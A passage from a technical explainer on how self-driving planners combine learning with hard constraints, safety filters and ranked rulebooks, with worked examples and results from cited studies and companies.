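Setting d to zero makes the limit a hard constraint in theory, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. But training can only estimate that average from simulated driving. After 100,000 kilometres without a violation, the true rate could still be about 3 per 100,000 kilometres (at the 95 per cent confidence level). With d at zero, the cost can also never be below the limit, so λ can rise but never fall. Every violation then makes the policy permanently more cautious, and the car may end up not moving at all, as it did with a crash penalty of 20 million points.

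Another option is to use a separate weight, written λ(s), for each situation. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one such method, called Feasible Actor Critic. With separate weights, careful driving on the motorway can't make up for running red lights in town. But the software still estimates an average cost for each situation, and a rare violation can barely raise that average.

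Results from 2026 with simulated cars also show that a cap is weaker than a hard constraint. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained driving policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and assigned a cost to breaking rules written in temporal logic. With a strict limit of 0.02 on the average cost, the collision rate, which the limit did not directly cap, was 0.143. That was 45 per cent lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but still too high to put such a car on the road without a filter. One competing method was extremely timid, and its car survived for 9,460 simulation steps mainly because it hardly moved.

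### Moving every output into the permitted range

A projection layer is a final stage of the network that replaces any forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. It works much like a filter that finds the closest permitted command, except that training passes through the layer, so the network learns from the corrected output.

For example, suppose a car's tyres can provide a total acceleration of up to 5 metres per second squared, shared between braking and cornering. The network proposes braking at 6 and cornering at 4.5, for a total of √(6² + 4.5²) = 7.5. The nearest permitted combination is braking at 4 and cornering at 3. In imitation learning, the loss would compare that combination with what the human driver did.

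This can hide mistakes from the training. If the network had proposed braking at 12 and cornering at 9, the layer would also have produced 4 and 3. A loss that looks only at the corrected output can't tell the two proposals apart, so it gives the network no reason to prefer the more sensible one. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, deal with this by adding a second, smaller term:

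loss = ‖u_S − u_data‖² + 0.1 × ‖u_NN − u_data‖²

Here u_S is the corrected output, u_NN is the network's own proposal and u_data is the expert's action.

Their layer also solves a timing problem. Finding the exact nearest permitted point can take many rounds of calculation, and a vehicle can't wait. The layer therefore starts at the centre of the permitted range, an ellipse, and moves towards the proposal in a fixed number of steps. Findeisen and colleagues prove that the result is permitted after every step, so the software can stop at any time, although stopping early gives a command that isn't quite the nearest one. In one test, the average distance from the exact answer fell from about 1.4 metres per second squared with one step to about 0.1 with ten.

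Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection*, tested a projection layer on a planner for a car-sized vehicle that had to cross a 40-by-20-metre area with eight obstacles. The layer checked the network's path for clearance, sharp turns and gaps between points, adjusted it, and repeated this up to 50 times. The researchers first trained the network with soft penalties and switched on the layer near the end, because strict limits tend to make training unstable if they apply from the start.

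Across 20,000 test scenes, the planner with the layer reached its goal without a collision in 88.75 per cent of cases, compared with 55.22 per cent for a similar network trained only with soft penalties. Raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 1.2 increased the second network's success rate only from 49 to 55 per cent, and at 1.5 the rate fell to zero because the planner stopped well short of the goal.

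The projection layer's limits were not completely hard either, because it stops after 50 rounds to keep to its time limit and can return a path that still breaks a rule. Allowing 100 rounds raised the success rate only to 89.84 per cent. A simulated car following the planned paths in CARLA succeeded in 80.40 per cent of tests, compared with 41.70 per cent for the soft version. All the obstacles were stationary, so these results don't show how well the layer would work in moving traffic. Hybrid A*, a conventional search method, succeeded in 98.80 per cent of the planning scenes but took about 12 seconds per path, while the network took less than a tenth of a second.

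Every training method builds in a bad limit as readily as a good one. In a toy-car experiment, *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) imposed a maximum acceleration on a policy that learned from expert driving. The policy obeyed the limit but hit more pedestrians than the expert had, because it could not brake hard enough.

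### Learning preferences and leaving safety unlearned

A year before they published RSS, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that developers should put hard constraints entirely outside the learning process. They reasoned that if ordinary manoeuvres score between −1 and 1, holding the accident probability to one in a billion per manoeuvre requires a crash penalty of well over a billion points.

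Such a penalty makes the average reward almost impossible to measure, because the reward's variance is roughly p × r², which here is at least a billion. Suppose the software practises a manoeuvre in batches of a million attempts, with an accident probability of one in a billion. Almost every batch will contain no accident, so reckless driving will appear to carry no penalty. In the one batch in a thousand that has an accident, the average reward will drop by 1,000 points.

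Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore divided the driving policy in two. The learned part looks at the scene and outputs what they call Desires:

- a target speed;
- a position across the road, which can be the centre of a lane or the line between two lanes;
- a label for every other vehicle, which tells the car to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep a distance from it.

The other part, which involves no learning, converts the Desires into costs and searches for the cheapest trajectory. For example, if the label for another vehicle is "give way", the car should reach the point where their paths cross at least half a second after that vehicle. The cost is

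max(0, t_other − t_car + 0.5)

where the two times are the moments at which each vehicle reaches the crossing point. If the other vehicle gets there after 0.6 seconds and the car after 0.8, the cost is 0.3. The cost disappears if the car arrives half a second behind or later.

These costs are soft constraints, but the search also has hard ones. It excludes any trajectory that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same moment. If the learned part wrongly selects going ahead of a vehicle that won't slow down, the planner searches for a way to go first only among trajectories that keep clear of that vehicle. The mistake should lead to rude or hesitant driving rather than a crash.

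The researchers' claim that this division always ensures safety is too strong, because the planner checks distances against predicted positions, which can be wrong. The trajectories in their experiment were also only one second long. A car travelling at 16 metres per second, the speed in their example, needs about 2.7 seconds to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it could follow an acceptable one-second trajectory into a position from which it can no longer stop in time. The RSS distances remove much of this risk because they include the whole stopping distance.

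Their test case was a double merge, in which vehicles join a road from both sides and many need to cross to the opposite side. The learned part made a series of small decisions, such as whether to change lanes and whether to go, stay or push in, so an engineer could see why the car acted as it did. It first learned by imitating human drivers and then improved in simulation, where two groups of cars took turns learning for ten rounds. The software was proprietary, and the researchers did not compare it with other methods. They call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, so the case for the design depends on the argument about rare accidents.

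### Training with the filter on

A developer who plans to use a safety filter can switch it on during training or add it after the planner is trained. Training with the filter on prevents most crashes during exploration and lets the planner adapt to the way the filter changes its commands. However, the planner may come to rely on those corrections.

Suppose the planner proposes accelerating towards a stopped car, the filter brakes instead, and nothing bad happens. If training credits that outcome to "accelerate", the planner learns that accelerating towards stopped cars is fine, which is true only while the filter is working. Developers can prevent this by recording the action the car actually carried out, which some learning algorithms allow, or by subtracting points whenever the filter steps in.

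An early design for cars took the second approach. Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, trained a network in the CARLA simulator to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that had right of way. The network controlled the throttle. A written rule compared when the two cars would reach the point where their paths crossed. If the turning car didn't have time to go first and had only just enough room left to stop, an emergency brake took over. The network lost 25 points for every time step the brake was in control.

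In the three runs that Aksjonov and Kyrki describe, the trained car went first when it had time and otherwise slowed down to let the other car pass, and it never triggered the emergency brake. They also trained a network without the 25-point penalty. When this car had to give way, it kept going until the brake stopped it. It was just as safe, but it wasted energy and gave its passengers a rougher ride. Both networks trained with the brake active, so the comparison shows the value of the penalty rather than the brake. The test involved only one other car, and the researchers present it as a proof of concept.

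Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, made a more direct comparison with a small drone that had to fly a figure of eight. When the filter was on, training subtracted points in proportion to the square of each correction, so a small nudge cost much less than a complete override. When it was off, training could subtract a fixed amount for each violation instead. The table shows scores in simulation, where the maximum is 250:

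| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter off, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Filter off, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter on, light correction penalty | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter on, correction penalty 10 times higher | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter on, correction penalty 100 times higher | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

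The drone in the third row relied heavily on its filter. It flew as well as any of the others with the filter, but without it the score fell from 212.6 to 11.2. A much higher correction penalty removed the drop in the average score and barely reduced performance in normal use. The filter was still necessary, because every version of the drone broke some limits without it.

Training with the filter on had little effect on how well the drone flew in the end. The best score was 214.1, compared with 210.3 for a drone that trained with a violation penalty and received its filter later, and scores within each group typically varied by about 14 points. The difference was also small on a real drone, which scored 316.1 out of 375 against 311.7. The filter affected the training itself much more. It almost eliminated violations, and the simulated drone needed 2.5 times fewer interactions to reach a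 score of 200, although each one took about five times as long to compute.

In the experiments by Findeisen and colleagues, the better choice depended on the amount of training data. They also used simulated drones, which learned by imitation to fly through narrow mazes. Each figure is the number of flights out of 108 that reached the goal:

| Training examples | Trained with filter, filter on | Trained without filter, filter added | Trained with filter, filter removed | No filter at all |
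|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 | 78 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 54 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 102 | 72 | 102 |

No drone with an active filter hit a wall, and the unsuccessful flights ran out of time. With 10,000 examples, training with the filter was clearly better than adding it afterwards. Some drones that received it afterwards got stuck at a bend. The network commanded forward motion, the filter reduced the command to zero, and because the drone hadn't moved, its sensors showed the same scene and the network repeated the command. Drones trained with the filter produced a slightly different command, which left them enough forward acceleration to get through.

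With more examples, adding the filter afterwards gave more arrivals, but the difference between 96 and 102 may amount to one maze in one training run. The 108 flights came from six mazes, three training runs and six starting positions, and every number in the table is a multiple of six. This suggests that all six starting positions in a maze usually succeeded or failed together.

Even with the full set of examples, the filter corrected about two fifths of the network's proposals. Most of those corrections were probably minor, since the forbidden proposals were typically only about 2 per cent outside the permitted range and wouldn't necessarily cause a collision. But the network hadn't learned exactly where the limits were, even though it had copied an expert that always stayed within them. A car's planner might do better or worse, because these drones flew through mazes with fixed walls and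 no other traffic.

Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained with the filter on can eventually perform as well as the best policy that never breaks the constraint, even if the learning algorithm has no information about the filter. Their proof requires a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable failure and allows all others. In tests on simulated benchmark robots, training with the filter caused no constraint violations, and the final performance was at least as good as without it.

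No car has a perfect filter, and one that is too strict also limits what the planner learns. If a filter forbids a car from edging into slow traffic, a planner trained with it will never practise the manoeuvre and may keep waiting at the side of the road even after engineers relax the rule. Oh and colleagues recommend training with the most permissive filter that still prevents failures. For a car, this means that engineers who loosen a limit may have to retrain the planner.

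## What developers let the learned part decide

Filters and training methods can keep a learned planner within limits, but developers still have to choose how much of the driving to leave to it. At one extreme, the planner handles only the situations that written rules leave open. At the other, a network produces the steering and acceleration directly, with few or no written rules around it.

| Division of work | Ordinary driving | Role of written rules | Used or defended by |
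|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules | Settle every scene they cover | Aptiv, in an early proposal |
| Learning first | Learned planner | Govern rare dangers | Aurora |
| Learning with a full check | Learned planner | Set limits that a separate layer checks on every plan | Waymo |
| Nearly everything learned | Learned planner | Little or none | Tesla |

Most of what outsiders know about commercial systems comes from the companies that sell them. Their descriptions are good evidence of how they divide decisions between the learned policy and the fixed rules, but much weaker evidence that the systems are safe.

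### Rules first, learning for the rest

Glen De Vos of Aptiv wanted rules to govern basic safe operation and AI to handle any scene that no rule covered. Engineers building such a car need a test for whether the rules cover the current scene, and that test depends on why the rules might fall short.

At a red light, the rules permit only one action, which is to stop. In other situations they permit more than one, as when a car on a slip road may join the traffic in any of several gaps. Software can tell these cases apart by generating candidate trajectories and deleting those that break a rule. If the remaining candidates all amount to the same manoeuvre, the rules have determined what the car will do. Otherwise, the learned planner chooses among them.

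At other times, nobody foresaw the scene, such as someone trying to drag a sofa off the road. The software can compare the scene with a list of conditions the rules cover, including road types, weather and kinds of object. It can also use a learned score for how closely the scene resembles the training data. Both methods can fail. If the car's perception software doesn't report the sofa, the scene looks like an empty road, which the rules cover.

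Another component then chooses which planner's trajectory the car follows. If it used a single threshold, control could switch several times a second between planners with different trajectories when a scene scored near that threshold. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, for example by giving control to the learned planner when a coverage score falls below 0.6 and returning it to the other planner only when the score rises above 0.8. The new trajectory also has to start from the car's current position, speed and steering angle, or the passengers will feel a jolt.

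General limits still apply after the hand-over. The car can keep a safe distance from an object, and stay on the road and within its braking ability, without identifying the object. The learned planner can therefore choose only plans within those limits, and the car can still make a safe stop if the planner finds no acceptable one.

### One merge, step by step

Suppose a self-driving car is on a slip road at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with 300 metres left before its lane ends. Traffic on the main road is travelling at 20 metres per second. The rule layer enforces three limits:

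- **Speed:** the car may not exceed 25 metres per second.
- **Minimum gap:** when it enters the main road, it must have at least 22 metres clear in front and behind. This is the RSS distance at 20 metres per second for a car with good brakes, treated here as fixed for simplicity.
- **Duty to yield:** nobody on the main road should have to brake harder than 1 metre per second squared to keep that distance.

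The car is 5 metres long, so it needs a gap of at least 49 metres. The gaps in traffic are 45, 60 and 90 metres long, so the car can't use the 45-metre one.

To reach the 60-metre gap, the car can accelerate at 1.25 metres per second squared for four seconds and enter the middle of the gap at the speed of the traffic, with 27.5 metres on each side. If it entered at 15 metres per second instead, the driver behind would be going 5 metres per second faster than the car and have only 5.5 metres to spare. That driver would have to brake at about 2.3 metres per second squared, so the duty to yield forbids merging this way.

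The 90-metre gap is further back. The car can hold its speed for 12 seconds while the gap catches up, then accelerate as before and enter it 250 metres along the slip road. If the gap closes at the last moment, the car still has 50 metres to stop, which is just enough if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

The rules permit both plans, so the learned planner decides which gap to take and when. The better choice depends on how the other drivers behave. If the vehicle behind the 60-metre gap is travelling 3 metres per second faster than the rest, the gap will shrink to 48 metres in four seconds and become too short just as the car arrives. A planner trained on many merges might recognise that this driver isn't making room and wait for the larger gap.

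A learned planner can also pick up the pattern of moving over when the vehicles ahead begin to change lanes, as in the backed-up left turn that Motional's Balajee Kannan described to Tech Brew.

If the learned planner chooses badly here, the car should lose time or stop at the end of the slip road. It shouldn't crash, as long as the measured distances are correct and other drivers' behaviour fits the assumptions behind the 22-metre limit.

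### Learning the rules themselves from examples

Learning can also supply the rules. *A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2024) describes a system from the University of Waterloo in Canada in which people designed the structure and an algorithm learned the rules from labelled scenes.

Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, perform this manoeuvre". There are seven manoeuvres, including making an emergency stop, following another vehicle and driving at a set speed. When several rules apply, the system chooses the most conservative manoeuvre. A second set of rules determines details such as where to stop.

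For example, suppose a car approaches a junction with a stop line while a pedestrian is crossing. One rule calls for driving at the speed limit, another for slowing to a halt at the end of the lane because of the pedestrian, and a third for halting at the stop line. The system selects halting because it is more conservative than driving on. The second set of rules then selects the stop line as the place to stop.

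The algorithm learns the rules from scenes that an expert has labelled with the correct behaviour. If no rule produces the right behaviour for a scene, the algorithm adds a very general one, such as "always follow the vehicle ahead". If a rule applies in a scene where it shouldn't, the algorithm adds a condition to that rule. The algorithm repeats these steps until the rules reproduce every label.

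When the finished car behaves badly, engineers can look up the labelled scenes that led to the faulty rule. They then remove irrelevant details from the scene where the car behaved badly, label it and run the algorithm again.

The researchers used 683 scenes to produce 330 rules for choosing manoeuvres and 16 for settling details. Of the 330, 111 trigger an emergency stop. Engineers needed 63 of those only to catch badly formed data while they were connecting the software. The other 48 show the limits of what the system can handle, so engineers can read them to check its coverage.

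The car drove 110 kilometres on busy urban roads, and its safety driver intervened 58 times, about once every 1.9 kilometres. Bouchard and colleagues express this as roughly 98 per cent autonomy, similar to the figure for an early end-to-end network, but acknowledge the comparison isn't rigorous.

About 64 per cent of the interventions happened in situations the system wasn't designed for. Most involved road users that its software couldn't detect, including animals, bicycles and heavy vehicles. An emergency-stop rule can't respond to a cyclist the software doesn't detect, so the safety driver had to intervene.

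The other 36 per cent came from excessive caution. The car waited at junctions because its tracking software couldn't distinguish parked vehicles from slow-moving ones.

### Scenes with neither rules nor data

A learned planner that handles only the scenes that rules don't cover would take over when its training is least useful. Engineers mostly write rules for situations they have seen or can easily imagine, and those situations are also the most common in recordings. A scene without a rule is therefore likely to be rare in the training data too.

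Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, thinks end-to-end driving works well in normal or near-normal conditions, but that cars could fail badly when a scene doesn't match the patterns they have seen.

The objection is much weaker for choices like the merge. Rules leave that choice open because several answers are acceptable, and recordings contain plenty of merges. The objection applies mainly to scenes that nobody foresaw, and developers can answer it there in two ways.

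One way to supply driving experience that the cars lack is to simulate it. Waymo (2026) presents a model that generates camera and lidar images of scenes its cars have rarely or never met. In one demonstration, the simulation begins with a real event and continues with generated images as the car avoids a vehicle driving the wrong way.

To train a planner to handle a danger in simulation, engineers need only describe the danger and a way to score the outcome. The planner can then try many responses and keep the one that works. The engineers could perhaps write a rule for the danger instead, but they would have to specify the right response themselves. The advantage of simulation depends on the simulated road users behaving like real ones, and simulation doesn't help with dangers that never appear in it.

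The other reply is that a learned planner can apply general knowledge to a new scene. For example, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy says in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that the first FSD software released in China was trained without any Chinese driving data, and he shows the software reversing a car along a narrow mountain road to let another car pass. Such videos show that a network can handle some unfamiliar scenes, but a company chooses which videos to show.

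Neither reply removes the need for a car to recognise situations it can't handle. Gadd argues that a learned system facing an unknown object should at least be able to identify which part of the scene it doesn't understand. The car could then slow down or keep a greater distance.

### Relying on rules when a scene is unfamiliar

A planner can also rely more on rules as a scene becomes less familiar, the reverse of what De Vos proposed. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner that takes a rule-based plan as its starting assumption and departs from it only as far as the training data justify.

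RuleFuser generates a set of candidate trajectories. A rule-based planner scores each one against seven ranked rules, which start with avoiding collisions, and converts the scores into probabilities. A neural network separately estimates how much evidence the training data provide for each candidate. The final probability of candidate k is

q_k = (N × p_k + n_k) / (N + n)

where p_k is the probability from the rules, n_k is the evidence from the data, n is the total evidence for all candidates, and N is a number that engineers choose. A larger N gives the rules more influence.

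Suppose N is 100, and the rules assign a probability of 0.8 to waiting and 0.2 to going. In a familiar scene, the network outputs 100 units of evidence for waiting and 900 for going. The probability of going is (20 + 900)/1,100, or about 84 per cent. In an unfamiliar scene, the network outputs evidence in the same ratio, but only 2 units for waiting and 18 for going. The probability of going falls to (20 + 18)/120, or about 32 per cent, so the car waits.

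The rules in this design are soft constraints, because enough evidence can outweigh them. If most recorded drivers roll through a certain kind of stop sign, the data could outweigh the rule to stop in the scenes that the network's training data covers best. A car would still need a separate filter to enforce the stop.

The researchers trained RuleFuser on driving in Boston and tested it in Singapore, then did the reverse. The cities differ in road layout, traffic density and the side of the road on which people drive. These are the results in the unfamiliar city:

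| Trained in, tested in | Failure | Network alone | Rules alone | RuleFuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, Singapore | Collision | 0.59% | 0.36% | 0.34% |
| Boston, Singapore | Leaving the road | 0.45% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Singapore, Boston | Collision | 1.05% | 1.12% | 0.90% |
| Singapore, Boston | Leaving the road | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

RuleFuser improved on the network's combined safety score by 58 per cent in Singapore and 19 per cent in Boston. Patrikar and colleagues report the average, 38 per cent. But in Singapore the rules alone achieved nearly all of that improvement. The Boston result is better evidence for combining the two, because RuleFuser had fewer collisions there than either the rules or the network alone.

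The rule-based planner performed poorly on its own in Boston, partly because it assumed that every other vehicle would keep a constant speed. In one example, it planned to move off too slowly and the vehicle behind ran into it. Other drivers are hard to predict with a simple formula, and the network predicted them better.

RuleFuser's measure of familiarity, which it calls evidence, also gave uneven results. Average evidence fell by about two-thirds when the planner trained in Boston was tested in Singapore, but by only about a fifth when the one trained in Singapore was tested in Boston. The researchers point out that many scenes in an unfamiliar city are ordinary, such as following a lane. Even so, a drop of a fifth seems small, given that people in the two cities drive on opposite sides of the road.

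The added safety made the planner's paths less like a human driver's. Their average distance from the human driver's path was 0.96 metres in Singapore and 0.85 metres in Boston, up from 0.76 and 0.57 metres with the network alone. All these results come from three-second plans compared with recorded traffic, and the researchers left closed-loop tests for later work.

### Aurora's rules for rare dangers

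The truck developer Aurora also prefers rules where data are scarce. Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment* that Aurora's system generates many possible trajectories, ranks them and follows the best one, repeating this many times a second.

The system learns to rank trajectories mainly from recordings of expert drivers. A learned function gives each trajectory a reward R, and the trajectory's probability is proportional to e^R. If three trajectories have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Training adjusts the function so that the trajectory the expert chose becomes the most probable. For situations that experts rarely meet, people compare the system's options in virtual tests and label the better one.

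Bagnell thinks learning suits most driving because other road users need the truck to be predictable, and a truck that followed inflexible rules would seem robotic. But Aurora also writes "invariants", properties that must hold throughout the drive. Many of them deal with very rare situations, such as a vehicle travelling the wrong way on a motorway or another driver running a red light. Recordings of expert drivers handling these situations may not exist. Where they do, the experts may have reacted badly because the situation was new to them too.

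Other, more general invariants are that the truck must not leave the roadway or avoid one expected collision by causing another. Engineers can enforce some limits before ranking by generating only trajectories the truck can physically drive. They apply more complicated requirements during ranking, because generative models often produce trajectories that violate them. Bagnell compares these failures to image generators drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers.

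A written rule works only if the software can identify what the rule refers to, such as the roadway in "don't leave the roadway". Engineers also have to anticipate each rare danger, so fixed rules don't help much with something like a sofa in the road unless a general rule about obstacles covers it.

Aurora's argument still seems stronger than De Vos's for dangers that engineers can name. Wrong-way drivers are a known danger, so it makes little sense to wait for enough recordings of head-on encounters. However, Bagnell is describing his own company's design, and he gives no figures for how often the invariants change the truck's decision or prevent a crash.

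### Checking every learned plan separately

Waymo lets a learned model propose trajectories in every scene, but a separate layer of onboard software can reject them. In December 2025, Waymo described the model as having a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The slow part is a vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, the slow part can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if the lanes beside the vehicle are physically clear.

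In August 2026, Waymo called the separate layer a "hard backstop". Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, meaning they sometimes produce false output with confidence. He argued that a chatbot's user can ask again, but a car can't undo the consequences of an error.

Waymo describes the validation layer as independent, but that independence may be limited. According to the company's 2025 account, the component that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the planner and the validation layer rely on the same sensor-processing network and it misses a pedestrian, the validation layer could approve a trajectory that hits that pedestrian.

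Waymo also reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure covers its whole service, so it doesn't measure how much the checking layer contributes.

NVIDIA has built a second driving system rather than only a checker for the learned one. NVIDIA says that DRIVE AV, its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses an end-to-end network for core driving and a parallel "classical" safety system for backup and guardrails. TechDefused reports that the classical system mirrors the network's functions and makes decisions engineers can fully trace, and that a "policy and safety evaluator" determines which system is active.

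A backup that can drive is more useful than one that can only brake, because it can move the car out of an intersection or around an obstacle. But, as in the Simplex design, the evaluator has to switch to the backup early enough for it to help.

Mobileye's design relies heavily on both rules and learning. Mobileye says it bases its driving policy on the RSS rules and that its safety methodology separates the policy from perception. The company has since added what it calls Artificial Community Intelligence. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes how the system is trained by reinforcement learning in a simulation with many road users, so that it learns how one car's decision affects everyone else's.

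If RSS still limits the resulting decisions, this arrangement is close to the one Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2016, in which a learned policy decided who should go first and other software kept the car at a safe distance. Mobileye's claim that a car following RSS will never cause an accident also assumes that the car perceives its surroundings accurately.

### Tesla's case for learning nearly everything

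Tesla argues that engineers can't write down what people want from a driver. Elluswamy (2025) describes a single end-to-end network in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk for the ICCV computer-vision conference. Tesla previously used separate modules, which were easier to debug.

One of his examples is braking for an obstacle. Braking early wastes time and braking late makes passengers uncomfortable, and the best moment depends on the speed and the situation. In another example, a driver on a two-way road comes to a large puddle, sees that the oncoming lane is empty, and uses it to go round. To write this as a cost function, an engineer would have to assign a number to driving through a puddle and compare it with the risk of using the oncoming lane.

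Elluswamy's other examples concern animals' intentions. An FSD car waited for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road, while an unoccupied car reversed and went round some stationary geese. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he called such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the thought experiment about whom a runaway tram should hit. He argued that networks trained on human driving learn human values.

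He also makes the engineering argument that separate modules can lose information about uncertainty. In one of his videos, a car ahead starts to spin away from the Tesla's lane. The Tesla brakes at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car hits a barrier and bounces back. Software that braked only for objects moving towards its path would have reacted later.

These are good arguments for learning preferences, but they don't show that hard limits are unnecessary. Suppose the car takes four seconds to pass the puddle at 10 metres per second, and oncoming traffic might be travelling at 15. The two vehicles would approach each other at 25 metres per second, so the car needs at least 100 metres of clear road, plus a margin. An engineer can write that condition without deciding how unpleasant the puddle is. Whenever the condition holds, the network could choose whether to use the oncoming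 lane.

Hard limits also matter because human driving data include rolling stops and other bad habits. Elluswamy didn't mention a separate layer of written limits in his 2025 talk, so outsiders can't tell whether Tesla has one.

Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida that tracing an end-to-end network's mistake to its source becomes almost impossible. Elluswamy replies that the network can also output the traffic lights and road edges it detects, along with explanations in plain language, which developers can use to debug it. These outputs help with diagnosis, but they restrict the car only if other software compares them with the planned action and can overrule it.

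Tesla's cars have a form of cross-checking. Elluswamy said in 2026 that each car has two chips running copies of the network, and that one can take over if the other fails. This protects against broken hardware but gives little protection against bad driving decisions, because two copies of the same network will tend to make the same mistakes.

Wayve, which also uses one large network, places more emphasis on the design around it. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says developers can't simply add data and hope hallucinations disappear. He wants an architecture that learns from data throughout but is still "safe by design".

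Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, says the company has turned that architecture into a product, with robotaxi trials through Uber from 2026 and privately owned cars from 2027. The first private cars will offer hands-off driving, but the human driver will remain responsible. Neither Kendall's statement nor the investor's shows what limits the architecture enforces, so "safe by design" remains a company claim.

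Other companies keep some structure inside the network. Mathias Pillin of the car-parts supplier Bosch told a conference that his company trains perception, sensor fusion and planning together but keeps them as separate blocks. Yoshida reports that Pillin didn't clearly answer when asked how well people could interpret the data passing between the blocks.

### Why cars don't learn while driving

All these systems depend on learning, but the cars generally don't learn on the road. Developers train a network, test it and then freeze it, so its internal numbers stay the same until the next software release. A frozen network still responds to new scenes, but exactly the same input will normally produce the same output.

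According to NVIDIA's safety report, a data-centre computer trains the model and engineers test it in simulation before the car's computer runs it. The large models may never run in the car. The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) explains that NVIDIA intends its Alpamayo model to act as a "teacher" in the cloud, while smaller versions run in vehicles. Waymo trains smaller "student" models in a similar way. Developers have to test the student separately, because it may not have learned everything the teacher can do.

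The network still learns from experience on the road, but more slowly. At Waymo, the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records and in simulation. The company generates better alternatives, trains the next version on them and checks the result in simulation. It releases that version only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving model would be "grading its own homework". However, the Critic and the driving model both come from the same underlying AI model, so they may share some weaknesses.

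Tesla tests newer networks by replaying old failures. In one case, FSD passed too close to someone walking a dog at night and the driver intervened. Engineers rebuilt the scene in a simulator that generates video for all the car's cameras and confirmed that a newer network left more room. They can also alter a recording, for example by making a nearby vehicle cut in.

If cars changed their own networks while driving, those tests would no longer apply to the software on the road. One car might learn a bad habit from an unusual street, and thousands of cars could soon have thousands of different driving policies. Elluswamy warns that even a deliberate fix for one problem can cause another, which is why Tesla tests each new network on a large collection of old problems.

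A new release can therefore weaken old safety evidence. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yoshida that a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that its earlier safety record still applied would be suspect. Developers have to test even a smaller update together with the rule layer, because the new planner may bring the car into situations that the old one avoided, where nobody has tested the existing rules.

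## When rules conflict or forbid the right action

Each hard constraint rules out some plans, and together they can rule out every available plan. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) comes round a bend, and a fallen crate is in its lane 15 metres ahead. The car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. One rule forbids hitting the crate, and another forbids crossing the double solid line beside the lane. Every trajectory breaks at least one of these rules, so a planner that accepts only permitted trajectories finds none.

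The car is still moving, and if it uses a fallback such as braking in lane, it will hit the crate at about 24 km/h. An engineer who programmed that fallback has in effect put not crossing a painted line ahead of avoiding the collision.

### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the robotaxi developer nuTonomy handled such conflicts. Under this approach, every situation has a solution, so if every outcome is bad, the car has to pick the least bad one.

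In one version of the blocked-lane problem, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. This assumes that the other lane is empty.

If a vehicle is approaching in the other lane, both trajectories end in a collision. The researchers split the collision rule in two and give avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault priority over avoiding collisions that somebody else causes. With this order, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

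The test of both versions gave a planner false detections of two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed 12.9 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and reduced the impact speed. When avoiding at-fault collisions came first, it stayed in lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

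The second order therefore allowed a harder impact so that the car would not be at fault. Manufacturers have an interest in that choice because they pay for collisions that their cars cause. Censi and colleagues argue that such priorities should be set in national regulations after a public debate, not by engineers.

### What a rulebook contains

A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority between them. Each rule is a function r that assigns a number r(x) to an outcome x, which includes the movements of everyone in the scene. Zero means the outcome complies with the rule, and a higher number means a worse breach.

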